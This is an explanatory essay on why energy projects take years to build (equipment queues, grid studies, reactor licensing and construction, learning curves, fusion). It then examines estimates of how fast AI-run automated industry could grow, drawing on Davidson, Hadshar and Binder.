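Bell Laboratories demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but solar panels did not supply 1% of the world's electricity until about 2015. Building enough of an energy technology to matter requires factories, sites, power lines and permits, and often takes longer than inventing it.

### What energy projects wait for

Physical work, equipment backlogs, and permits and licences can all hold up an energy project. The table gives typical times, mostly for the United States. Some of these waits overlap, so adding the columns doesn't give a project's total length.

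| Project | Physical work | Queue for equipment | Permits, licences and grid studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farm | About 1 year | Over 2 years for a large transformer | 1–2 years for a grid study |
| Large gas plant | 2–3 years | 5 years or more for the turbine | 1–2 years for a grid study, plus an air permit |
| Nuclear plant | 3–10 years | Often years for the largest forgings | 12–18 months under new US deadlines, about 4 years before |
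| Transmission line | 2–3 years | 2–3 years for cables, over 5 for direct current | Often 5–10 years or more |
| Large transformer | Up to about a year | 1–3 further years | None of its own |

Transformers change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances, and every large power station needs one. Before the pandemic, a large transformer typically took 7 to 14 months from order to delivery, according to *24+ Month Lead Times* (Fayyaz, 2026). Power Magazine cites a 2025 survey in which American buyers waited 128 weeks on average, or about 29 months. If factories still need 7 to 14 months for each order, buyers spend the other 15 to 22 months in a queue, which more factories could remove.

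The queue for gas turbines is longer. *5-year waits and rising costs* (Noble) reports a wait of more than five years for a large turbine and 18 to 36 months for a small one. Worldwide orders rose from 58 gigawatts (GW) in 2024 to 100 GW in 2025. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) gives backlogs of 116 GW for GE Vernova, 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi's large turbines. Argus Media cites an estimate that the three companies can make about 30 GW a year. At that rate, their combined backlog would take more than seven years to clear. The manufacturers quote about five years, presumably because they are expanding their factories.

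Noble, who manages turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, thinks the limit is manufacturing capacity, not turbine technology. The industry needs more castings, factory space and skilled workers. AI could improve the design of a casting or the schedule of a factory, but companies would still have to build the foundries. Noble also warns that adding suppliers too quickly could lead to parts that wear out early, a problem customers might not discover for years. For now, AI is making the queue for turbines longer because data centres are ordering them too.

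Permitting is the main cause of delay for transmission lines, especially in rich countries, according to the International Energy Agency's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures*. For example, developers proposed SunZia, a line of about 885 kilometres between New Mexico and Arizona, in 2006. They started building it in 2023 and planned to finish in about three years. AI could draft environmental assessments and look for routes that fewer people object to, but it cannot make landowners agree or courts rule sooner.

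A developer with enough money can sometimes avoid the queues. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that the AI company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes one to two years. xAI installed the computers in an existing factory building and used mobile gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. There are not enough spare buildings and mobile turbines for every developer to do this.

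### Grid-connection studies

Before a new power station can connect, the grid operator simulates how it would affect power flows and voltages, including when a line fails. The operator then works out which lines need reinforcing and who should pay. Nearly all of this is cognitive work, so it is one of the best places in the energy industry to look for gains from AI.

PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in the eastern United States, studies proposed power projects in groups. For one group, the three phases of simulation took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days, or 15 months in all, according to PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026). The group shrank from 306 projects to 216 and then 130 as developers withdrew. Engineers have to recalculate the power flows and the remaining projects' bills after every withdrawal. Many developers also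 waited years for their study to begin. PJM's *Transition Cycle 2, Phase II System Impact Study Results* (2026) covers projects that entered the queue between October 2020 and March 2021.

Software can do the simulations much faster. In *Commissioner Rosner's Letters to ISOs/RTOs Regarding Interconnection Automation*, federal energy commissioner David Rosner told grid operators that a program had repeated a study of a large group of projects in ten days. He said the original study had taken nearly two years and produced largely similar results. pv magazine USA's *Grid operator PJM enters collaboration to streamline interconnection applications* (2025) identifies the program as SUGAR, which the Midwestern grid operator MISO uses, and describes it as automation, so recent AI may have contributed little to the speedup. The program also had an easier task than the engineers, because nobody withdrew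 or corrected an application while it was running.

PJM now uses HyperQ, an AI tool from Google's sister company Tapestry, to check applications. Some are 6,000 pages long, and HyperQ reads them in minutes instead of weeks, according to Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog*. PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) describes HyperQ's first large test, on 715 projects with a combined capacity of 201.5 GW. PJM still expects the full process to take one to two years and has not yet evaluated how much time the tool saves.

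Even if connection studies were instant, projects would still face other delays. By August 2026, developers had signed connection agreements with PJM for 51 GW of projects that they had not finished. Some had given up, and others were waiting for state permits or equipment. In 2025 PJM connected about 2.1 GW of new capacity, according to Energy-Storage.news' *PJM awards interconnection agreements to 23 BESS resources*. At that pace, connecting the signed projects alone would take about 24 years.

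Suppose a solar developer waits 15 months for the study, then orders a transformer that takes 33 months to arrive, and needs another six months to install it and finish the site. The project takes 54 months. If software cuts the study to ten days, the project takes just over 39 months, making it about 1.4 times faster. But a developer willing to risk the deposit could order the transformer on the first day. The study would then finish before the transformer arrived, and the project would take 39 months with or without the software.

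### Licensing and building a reactor

Reactor developers in the United States need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and an application can run to thousands of pages. The Department of Energy (2026) reports a test in which an AI tool called Gordian took one day to turn a safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into 208 pages of NRC licensing text, which normally takes a team of people four to six weeks. An expert reviewer judged the text rigorous. However, the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* reports that the tool sometimes confused the limit at which a reactor becomes unsafe with its normal operating range.

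Jackson Harter of Idaho National Laboratory, who uses AI daily to draft such documents, estimates that it gets him 70 to 90% of the way. He told Cowboy State Daily (*Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?*, 2026) that the expert still has to check the result and is responsible for it. The remaining 10 to 30% could use up much of the time saved, since finding a plausible-looking error in existing text can take longer than writing the passage correctly.

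The NRC also uses AI, and its chief data officer, Basia Sall, credits it with shorter reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from AI, because the rules changed at about the same time. A 2025 executive order required the NRC to set deadlines of at most 12 or 18 months. In October 2026 the commission also let applicants reuse test data from government demonstration reactors (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule*).

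Another new rule shortens the licensing process without any computation. Opponents of a licence can ask for a hearing, which used to wait until NRC staff had finished their technical review and often took years. *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that hearings now start during the review and must end within 6, 12 or 18 months, depending on their complexity. The hearing should therefore no longer add to the total time.

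Construction usually takes longer than licensing. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the owners applied for a licence for two new reactors in 2008 and received it in 2012. Builders poured the first concrete for one reactor in 2013, and that reactor entered commercial service in 2023. In Japan, builders connected the sixth reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa to the grid in 1996, just over three years after pouring its first concrete, even though it was the first of its design. Most of Vogtle's ten years therefore cannot have been physically necessary. Work at Vogtle began before engineers had finished the detailed design, and crews had to redo many parts.

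AI might therefore save more time by preventing construction mistakes than by drafting applications. Suppose a developer needs two years to prepare an application, 18 months to get a licence and six years to build. Halving the first two steps would save 21 months, while cutting construction from six years to four would save 24. Bill Gates, the founder of TerraPower, told Cowboy State Daily that the company, which is building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, already uses AI to check its plans and designs. Nobody has measured how much rework this avoids.

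### The learning curve

Building more of a technology usually makes it cheaper. Economists describe this with a learning curve:

cost = C₀ × (x/x₀)^(−b)

Here x is the total amount ever produced, C₀ is the cost when that total was x₀, and b measures how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). Solar panels have become roughly 20% cheaper with each doubling, which makes b about 0.32. At that rate, halving the cost takes about 3.1 doublings, because 0.8^3.1 is about 0.5, so x has to reach about 8.6 times its starting level.

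The formula contains no time, so the wait depends on how fast factories add to the total:

| Yearly growth in total production to date | Time to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| 10% | 23 years |
| 25% | 10 years |
| 40% | 6 years |
| 100% | 3 years |

If a manufacturer with ten years of past output never expanded, it would need another 76 years. An industry can move down the curve quickly only if it keeps building factories and finds buyers for their output.

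A learning curve is also only a correlation between production and cost. Production may lower costs by giving firms experience, but lower costs also increase sales, and research may be lowering costs at the same time. If research causes most of the decline, AI could bring prices down long before factories have made 8.6 times as many units.

### Can analysis replace production experience?

American weapons production in the Second World War is an unusually good test of how much experience lowers costs, because the government ordered weapons for military reasons and not because they had become cheap. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer (2022) used it to separate the effect of experience from improvements that would have come anyway, and attributed about half of the fall in costs to each. If AI doubled the pace of the other improvements and the gains from experience stayed the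 same, costs would fall 1.5 times as fast, so a product that would have halved in cost in nine years would do so in six. Cheaper products would also sell faster, which would add experience and shorten the time a little more.

Other studies add research to the learning curve as a second factor. Ger Klaassen and colleagues (2005) did this for wind power in Denmark, Germany and Britain. They estimated that costs fell by 5.4% with each doubling of installed capacity and by 12.6% with each doubling of accumulated research. These figures suggest that research has the stronger influence, but halving costs through research alone would still require accumulated research to grow about 35-fold.

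Two studies have estimated why solar panel costs fell. Gregory Nemet (2006) found that between 1980 and 2001 larger factories accounted for 43% of the fall and more efficient panels for 30%, while experience explained little. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik (2018) concluded that research was the most important cause between 1980 and 2012, although economies of scale were nearly as important after 2001. These results are encouraging for AI-accelerated innovation because they suggest that solar companies learned relatively little from repetition alone.

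But the accumulated research in these studies includes test cells, pilot lines and failed batches as well as analysis, and building larger factories also takes more than analysis. Some problems appear only in production. If a fault affects one solar cell in 10,000, a company has to make about 30,000 cells for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. AI might find the cause from a single photograph of the faulty cell, and a good simulation might predict the fault if engineers already understood the process. But if nobody thought to model the cause, such as a worn roller that scratches the glass, engineers have to run the factory to discover the fault.

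### Two million panels or one reactor

Making the first gigawatt of 500-watt solar panels takes two million units, so cumulative production doubles almost 21 times after the first panel. A single large nuclear reactor supplies a gigawatt without any doublings. Makers of small units can therefore correct mistakes thousands of times before a reactor builder gets a second try. Charlie Wilson and colleagues (2020) compared many energy technologies and found that those with smaller units tended to spread faster and fall in cost faster.

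Large plants are also harder to plan. In Bent Flyvbjerg's database of large projects, nuclear plants exceeded their budgets by 120% on average, and solar projects by 1%. Building many similar plants doesn't always lower costs. France built dozens of similar reactors from the 1970s onwards, and the later ones cost more per kilowatt, partly because the designs grew larger and more complicated. Costs fell in South Korea, which changed its designs and builders less.

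Several companies now hope to make small reactors in factories, but small reactors tend to cost more per kilowatt. By a common rule of thumb, a plant's cost grows with its capacity to the power of 0.6, so a reactor with a tenth of the capacity would cost a quarter as much, or 2.5 times as much per kilowatt. If costs fell by 20% with each doubling of the number built, the small reactor would match the large one's cost per kilowatt after about 17 units. If they fell by 10%, it would take more than 400. AI could reduce that number by improving the design before the first unit is built, but no one will know how quickly the cost of factory-made reactors falls until a factory has made several.

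### Fusion: controlling a plasma and building the machine

Fusion energy comes from joining light atomic nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The leading design is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine whose magnets hold a plasma (a gas of charged particles) at more than 100 million degrees. The plasma can move or change shape within thousandths of a second, so people cannot steer it by hand.

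In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a neural network had controlled the plasma in a tokamak in Lausanne. They trained it in a simulator, where it tried different voltages on the machine's 19 magnetic coils and earned a higher score the closer the plasma came to a target shape. The trained network ran the real machine without further adjustment and held the plasma in several shapes, including two separate plasmas at once. Engineers previously designed a set of separate controllers for such tasks, so the method could save them weeks of work on each new shape.

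Two years later, Jaemin Seo, Egemen Kolemen and colleagues used AI to avoid tearing instabilities, in which the magnetic field breaks up and the plasma can escape. They trained their system on past experiments at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. It could predict an instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead, which gave it time to change the heating and the plasma's shape.

Both systems worked on plasmas that get nearly all their heat from outside, but a power plant needs a plasma that mostly heats itself. The helium nuclei produced by fusion carry a fifth of the energy and pass it to the plasma. In 1997 the European tokamak JET produced 16 megawatts (MW) of fusion power from 24 MW of external heating, so the helium supplied only about 3 MW. ITER, a much larger international tokamak under construction in southern France, should produce 500 MW from 50 MW of external heating. Its helium would supply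 100 MW, twice as much as the external heating.

No tokamak has yet produced such a plasma, so AI has no measurements of one to learn from. Clean Air Task Force makes the same point about future fusion machines in general in *The Genesis Mission aims to accelerate fusion energy* (2026), because it expects them to encounter new physical phenomena. Engineers also need to find out whether a plant can make its own tritium and how long its walls survive, which depends partly on the radiation damage described earlier. Simulations can narrow the possible answers, but engineers have to run a machine to confirm them.

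ITER's managers once planned to start the reactor in 2025. Their 2024 schedule has research operation beginning in 2034 and work with deuterium and tritium in 2039. Much of the delay came from manufacturing defects that better plasma control would not have repaired. Some sections of the vacuum vessel did not fit together precisely enough to weld, and cooling pipes had cracked.

SPARC, a smaller tokamak near Boston, should start much sooner. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, founded in 2018, originally aimed to run it in 2025. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that SPARC would be nearly complete by the end of the year and produce its first plasma in 2027. By July, the company's chief executive considered it about 80% built and expected construction to finish in early to mid-2027, according to Fusion Energy Base's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises $1 billion*.

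SPARC can be small because it has stronger magnets, wound from the superconducting tape that took 19 years to reach the market. At a fixed ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre grows with the fourth power of the magnetic field. SPARC's field is about 2.3 times as strong as ITER's, which allows roughly 28 times the power per cubic metre. This is the most hopeful precedent for AI in fusion, because a better material or design can shrink the machine people have to build. But the tape still needed years of work on production lines.

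Commonwealth Fusion Systems wants its first commercial plant, the 400 MW ARC in Virginia, to start in the early 2030s, according to the American Nuclear Society's *From SPARC to ARC* (2026). If its demonstration reactor, SPARC, needs a year or two after first plasma to reach full performance, the results will arrive in 2028 or 2029. To meet the schedule, the company will have to design and order much of ARC before then. This overlap saves years if SPARC behaves as predicted, but the company may have to replace expensive parts if it doesn't. More accurate simulations would reduce that risk, and this is probably where AI can save the most time.

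### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission, a US government programme to speed up research with AI, by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, the mission's director, Darío Gil, wants to double within a decade the productivity of the roughly $1 trillion that Americans spend on research and development each year.

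The Department of Energy wants AI to help design, license, manufacture, build and operate nuclear reactors at least twice as fast and to cut their operating costs by more than half, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). For the grid, the department wants planning and connection decisions made 20 to 100 times faster, but aims to improve electricity cost and reliability by only up to 10%. This difference is realistic because these decisions are cognitive work, while cost and reliability also depend on physical equipment such as wires.

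The nuclear target is harder to reach. If a reactor takes four years to design and license and six to build, doubling the speed means finishing in five, so construction would have to become faster even if design and licensing took no time. The largest award so far, $60 million over three years for a project called Prometheus, covers construction as well as paperwork, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). Three years is too short to build a large reactor and see whether the methods worked.

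In July 2026 the US Department of Energy selected 278 projects and showed a recorded demonstration of a shared platform that gives researchers AI models, simulation tools and laboratory data. In October it awarded another $159 million to 12 larger projects, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026). In one of them, Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital twin, or computer model, of a fusion demonstration machine. Engineers could try experiments on the model before taking up time on the real machine, though they will need measurements from that machine to correct the model.

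In its first year, the programme mostly did preparatory work. Teams had prepared hundreds of datasets for AI, but Gil told FedScoop (*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*) that a huge amount of this work remained and that some scientific instruments still needed upgrading. He also said that money limited the programme. Industry had promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to AI models and other support, but Congress had not yet passed the 2027 budget. The Gordian test saved weeks on a document, but no official has yet credited the programme with opening a power station or transmission line sooner.

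### How fast energy systems have changed

Past energy transitions took decades. By Vaclav Smil's estimates, coal supplied about 5% of the world's energy in 1840 and half of it around 1900. Oil reached 5% around 1915 and has never supplied half. These transitions were slow partly because people had to open mines and wells, lay railways and pipelines, and replace machines that ran on the old fuel. A power station can run for 40 years, which also slows its replacement.

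Individual countries have moved faster. Nuclear power supplied about 8% of France's electricity in 1974 and about 75% in 1990. The government had one state-owned utility order dozens of reactors from one manufacturer, so builders could work on many sites at once. Each reactor still took about six years to build.

Solar power grew faster than many experts expected. In 2009 the world had about 23 GW of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency projected 244 GW by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016, supplied mainly by factories in China. That growth amounted to 3.4 doublings of capacity, enough to cut the cost of panels by about 53% at a learning rate of 20%. The agency had badly underestimated how fast companies could build production lines and how many people would buy cheap panels.

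Solar's share of the world's electricity rose from about 1% in 2015 to about 7% in 2024. Companies achieved most of this growth by copying and improving a known product, before AI could do much research. How long such growth can continue depends partly on how quickly each panel generates as much energy as was used to produce it. It also depends on the grid, since a solar farm that takes a year to build can already wait more than two years for its transformer.

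## Whether automated industry could remove the physical limits

A solar developer who waits more than two years for a transformer is mostly waiting for factory capacity. If AI could run robots that build factories, and those factories made more robots, the shortage might disappear. Researchers could also have far more laboratories, test chambers and field plots. Writers on AI call this runaway growth of physical production an industrial explosion.

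Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how automated industry might remove the physical limits. They think some technologies may not advance faster until the industrial explosion has begun, because researchers first need more equipment for experiments. How much the equipment would help depends on how fast industry could copy itself and whether a shortage of equipment caused the delay.

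### Why robots would follow software

Davidson and Hadshar expect physical production to accelerate sharply after the intelligence explosion, a hypothesised rapid rise in AI ability driven by AI doing AI research. Production would lag because data on physical tasks are expensive to collect, whereas developers can train AI for cognitive work on documents and screen recordings. Production would also grow more slowly than AI ability. AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot technology takes one to four years to do the same. Copying makes a bigger difference, because a company can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it has trained one, but would need years to make millions of even a perfect humanoid robot.

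They expect AI-directed human labour to come first, then fully automated robot factories, then nanotechnology, in which tiny machines assemble products. In the first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones and get advice from AI as they do each task. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and the number of manual workers would double as people left office jobs that AI had taken over.

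The tenfold figure is probably too high. The factor of three comes from comparing top firms with average ones, but top firms may also have better machines, locations or products. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, assumes a much smaller gain in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). In the American data he uses, a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and he assumes that AI can close only about a third of such gaps. Extra workers also need equipment to work with, and a steelworks that doubles its staff still has the same furnaces.

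Robot factories would remove the limit on the number of workers. The robots, machine tools and factories would together have to make every part they need, but no single robot would have to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with today's physical technology and plentiful AI, the first doubling of all this equipment would take about a year. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to about half the value of their buildings and machines. If they put all of it into new buildings and machines, they could double what they have in about two years, and better management by AI might halve that time.

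An estimate based on the price of robots is similar. A humanoid robot that costs $100,000, works day and night and is twice as productive as an average worker could do $240,000 worth of work a year, enough to pay for itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories raises the estimate to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human cognitive work lowers it to about one year. Neither calculation is precise, and a line in the appendix gives "a few years" instead. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

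Growth could then accelerate as production experience makes robots cheaper. The authors expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the number of robots. If it takes three, and the first doubling lasts a year, then the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. After 15 doublings, not quite six years from the start, the next one would take about 11 days.

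But this assumes that when something becomes cheaper to make, it also becomes faster to make. Computing has become far cheaper, yet a wafer of advanced chips still takes about 90 days to produce, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. If robots become cheaper but not faster to make, their numbers will grow more slowly than we would expect from the cost figures.

### Fruit flies, rats and very small machines

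Davidson and Hadshar use animal populations to estimate the fastest rate at which robots could multiply. In good conditions, a fruit fly population can double in days and a rat population in about six weeks. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build up to complex machines. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks, though they call their note rough and have limited confidence in its methods.

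The animals show that physics allows such speeds, but they are a poor guide to industry. A fruit fly larva eats fruit that a tree needed months to grow. It builds itself out of soft materials at room temperature, without a copper mine, a steel furnace or a power line. Algae gather their own energy and can double within hours, but they can't be used to build heavy equipment such as cranes.

Making machines smaller is a less exotic way to speed up industry. An engineer commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that most industrial processes run five times faster if everything is five times smaller. The engineer estimates that a machine shop built at this scale, running around the clock with short-lived equipment, could copy itself in about five weeks. Ovens and electric motors are exceptions to the scaling rule, and the miniature economy would eventually have to build a full-sized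 one.

### An economy with two industries

In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder works from data on whole industries instead of single robots or animals. He uses input–output tables, in which a government records what every industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminium, for example, include the electricity, ore and machining used to make each dollar's worth of metal. Other statistics show how much equipment each industry has and how fast that equipment wears out. He can combine these data, using a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann, to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it used all its output to produce more of itself.

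An imaginary economy with two industries shows how this works. It has 100 identical machines, which can work in factories or power stations. A machine in a factory makes two new machines a year, using four units of electricity for each. A machine in a power station supplies eight units a year. Nothing wears out.

| Machines in factories | Machines in power stations | New machines a year if electricity were unlimited | New machines a year the electricity allows | Actual output a year |
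|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 180 | 20 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 | 40 | 160 | 40 |

The even split is best. Making one new machine a year then ties up half a machine in a factory and half a machine in a power station, so the maximum growth rate g is

g = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 1 per year

If every new machine starts work as soon as it is built, growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is 0.69/g, or about eight months, where g is the annual growth rate. If AI made the factories infinitely fast, their 0.5 would fall to zero, but the power stations' 0.5 would remain, so growth could not exceed 2 per year. Amdahl's law describes much the same limit on a project.

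### Doubling about once a year

Binder did this calculation for 398 American industries, using 2017 data. He assumes that robots and AI replace every worker and that production methods otherwise stay the same. In his central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and would earn that back in about six weeks of round-the-clock work at $30 an hour. Robots therefore make up only a small part of the economy. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, output would double in about two years.

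The table converts his growth rates into doubling times. Each row adds one complication to those above it.

| Complication | Factories on wartime shifts | Factories that never stop |
|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computing cost money | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction and delivery take time | 14 months | 9 months |
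| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

A robot economy would probably fall between the two columns. Machinery would grow from about 1% of output today to 17%, and construction from 5% to about 20%.

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes that firms can change their methods but can use only current or past technology. They could do without offices and drivers' cabs, build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and return to older processes that need more labour and less machinery. For example, a steel mill designed in 1947 might suit cheap robots better than one designed in 2017. With these changes, his central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months, before accounting for any consumption.

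### What delays and depletion do to growth

Construction delays slow this growth, but they don't set a fixed minimum for the doubling time. Suppose factories could multiply at a rate a if new ones were ready immediately, but each takes τ years to start work. The actual growth rate g then satisfies

g × e^(gτ) = a

The next table starts with a = 1 per year and then makes the factories more productive.

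| Productivity of factories | Doubling time with no delay | With a six-month delay | With a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 8 months | 12 months | 20 months |
| 10 times higher | 25 days | 3 months | 8 months |
| 100 times higher | 2.5 days | 6 weeks | 4 months |

An economy can double in less time than it takes to build a factory, because one productive factory supplies the materials for many others at once. But if each factory takes two years to build, making factories 100 times as productive speeds up growth less than fivefold.

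In his main results, Binder assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Because materials arrive gradually during construction, a six-month average corresponds to about a year of building. Most factories now take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its car factory in Shanghai in 168 days.

Depletion matters less for metals than for oil. As the best deposits run out, mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc might need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings. Mining is such a small industry that this would hardly slow the economy. But building enough machines and structures for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining oil reserves.

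Replacing fossil fuels would slow growth. Not counting construction delays, the economy would double about every 18 months on solar power with four hours of battery storage, or about every 17 months on nuclear power. The solar figure is optimistic because four hours of storage won't last through a winter night.

### Getting there from today's economy

All these doubling times assume the economy already has the best mix of industries for growth, but the United States has plenty of shops, offices and housing and makes few machine tools. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects electricity generation to double about four years after full automation, and again two years later. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

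His model of this transition has 71 industries and keeps people's consumption at or above today's level. Machinery and metal production could double within months because both industries are small today. Power generation is already large and needs a lot of equipment to expand, so energy output could not double within the first two years even if every spare dollar went into growth. Without construction delays, the first doubling would take 2.4 years in the fastest version. Reusing existing buildings and machines would save a few months at most.

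Research could benefit from automation earlier than the economy as a whole. Laboratories and field stations use a small part of national output, so a government that wanted more crop trials could give these facilities some of the first robots without waiting for electricity generation to double.

### Energy payback time

Energy payback time is the time an energy system takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. In the two-industry economy, a machine takes four units of electricity to make and supplies eight a year in a power station, so its payback time is six months. If electricity were the only constraint, the growth rate still could not exceed 1 divided by the payback time, or 2 per year, which is also the ceiling with infinitely fast factories.

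Binder estimates that if the American economy ran on electricity from today's kind of solar farm, power generation would have a payback time of almost 1.6 years. Energy alone would then limit the economy to one doubling every 13 months. To find out how much better engineering could shorten the payback time, he designed a solar system to last one year instead of the usual 25. Long-lived panels waste material in a very fast-growing economy, because the same material could have gone into several cheaper panels sooner.

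The panel in this design is a plastic film, like the sheets farmers lay over soil to keep weeds down. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre and contains two layers of perovskite, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Robots would unroll it on the ground and fasten it with steel staples. Aluminium lines would carry the power 1,000 kilometres. Batteries would store energy for the night by turning iron ore into iron, then release it by letting the iron rust again.

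Building all this takes about 900,000 joules for every watt of average output, and almost two thirds of that goes into the cables, converters and transmission line. One watt supplies 86,400 joules a day, so it takes about ten days to supply as much energy as construction used.

The factories that make the system also take energy to build. In a fast-growing economy most factories are young, so they have had little time to spread that energy over their products. If g is the growth rate per day, the limit follows from

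10.4 × g + 154 × g² = 1

The first term covers the energy that goes directly into the solar system, and the second covers the factories. Solving the equation gives a growth rate of about 5.4% a day, or one doubling every 13 days. The time it takes to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to about 16 days. With factories as heavy as today's, the doubling time would be about a month even before those delays.

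These are limits for energy production alone, and several parts of the design are unproven. Nobody has mass-produced panels of this kind or shown that they last a year outdoors. The battery relies on a catalyst that researchers have tested for hundreds of hours, but it would have to last a year, or 8,760 hours. Binder developed the design with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which also estimated the size of the factories and that most would take two to three weeks to build, far less than anything in today's industry.

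Some materials could also run short. Reaching around 100 terawatts, several times the world's present energy use, would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium. However, seawater contains more iodine, and other designs might not need caesium.

A short lifetime makes equipment easier to test. The maker of a 25-year panel has to estimate its lifetime from accelerated ageing tests, whereas the maker of a one-year panel can leave it outside for a year. If industry switched to short-lived equipment, it could avoid many of the long waits for wear to show. This would not help with products that have to last, such as a reactor vessel or a bridge.

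### Chips and other complicated machines

Solar films and steel are simple compared with the robots that would make them. Advanced chips are probably the robot component whose production is hardest to expand. Making them depends on lithography machines from a single company, ASML of the Netherlands, which needs thousands of specialised parts to build the machines. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI will probably automate chip production later than software research, and that building new chip factories causes the longest delays.

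When a reader suggested that advanced chips could hold back an industrial explosion, Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment the economy needs, and that firms could compensate for long lead times by expanding production early. He added that he had not studied the question in detail and that his data might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry.

That is a serious gap, because input–output tables mostly measure importance in dollars. The lithography machines used to make chips may be a tiny part of national output, but a robot factory cannot finish a robot without chips. The tables also average together products that cannot replace each other, so a country could have more than enough machinery in total and still lack the one machine it needs. Older chips are easier to make in quantity and might control many robots, so the chip shortage could be less severe than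 it looks.

It is also uncertain how many chips the robots would need. In the central case of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a server with eight AI chips can do the work of more than 100 people. But this depends on how much computing matches a human brain, and plausible estimates of that span four orders of magnitude. If it took 100 times as much computing as in the central case, a server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, would replace only about one worker. Cheaper computing could make up the difference within some years, but automation would start more slowly.

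### Robots in 2026

The Japanese company FANUC has run a factory near Mount Fuji since 2001 in which robots assemble other robots around the clock, according to IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025). This did not start an industrial explosion, because people still had to run the mines, smelters and chip factories that supplied the materials and parts, and because FANUC had no reason to make more robots than it could sell.

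Factories worldwide had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024 and were installing roughly half a million a year. Most of these are arms that repeat programmed movements. Davidson and Hadshar estimated in 2025 that fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots had ever been produced. Reaching tens of millions would require that total to double at least seven times.

Prices of humanoid robots are already approaching the level the calculations assume. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, according to Binder, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. But *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the current cost of humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, largely because companies make so few of them.

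Robots' abilities are further behind. Those with modern AI can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Binder argues that robots mainly lack better control, because people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s and to perform surgery. He expects an AI that can do every remote job to be able to operate a robot too. Remote surgery shows that machines can do delicate work under good control, but not that a cheap robot could do it all day in a dusty foundry, where a worn joint or a blocked camera would stop it.

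The argument therefore assumes full automation without showing that it will happen. Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and he accepts that they may be right. A few remaining human tasks would not stop growth at once. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, provided that the people who had done the other 19 could do the remaining one. An unemployed accountant could probably learn to load lorries, but might need years of training to repair a lithography machine.

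### Who would want the output, and who would allow it

A factory owner normally expands only if someone will buy the product. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, while the fastest growth would require reinvesting nearly all of it. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would still double every 20 months. He expects plenty of demand at first, because giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

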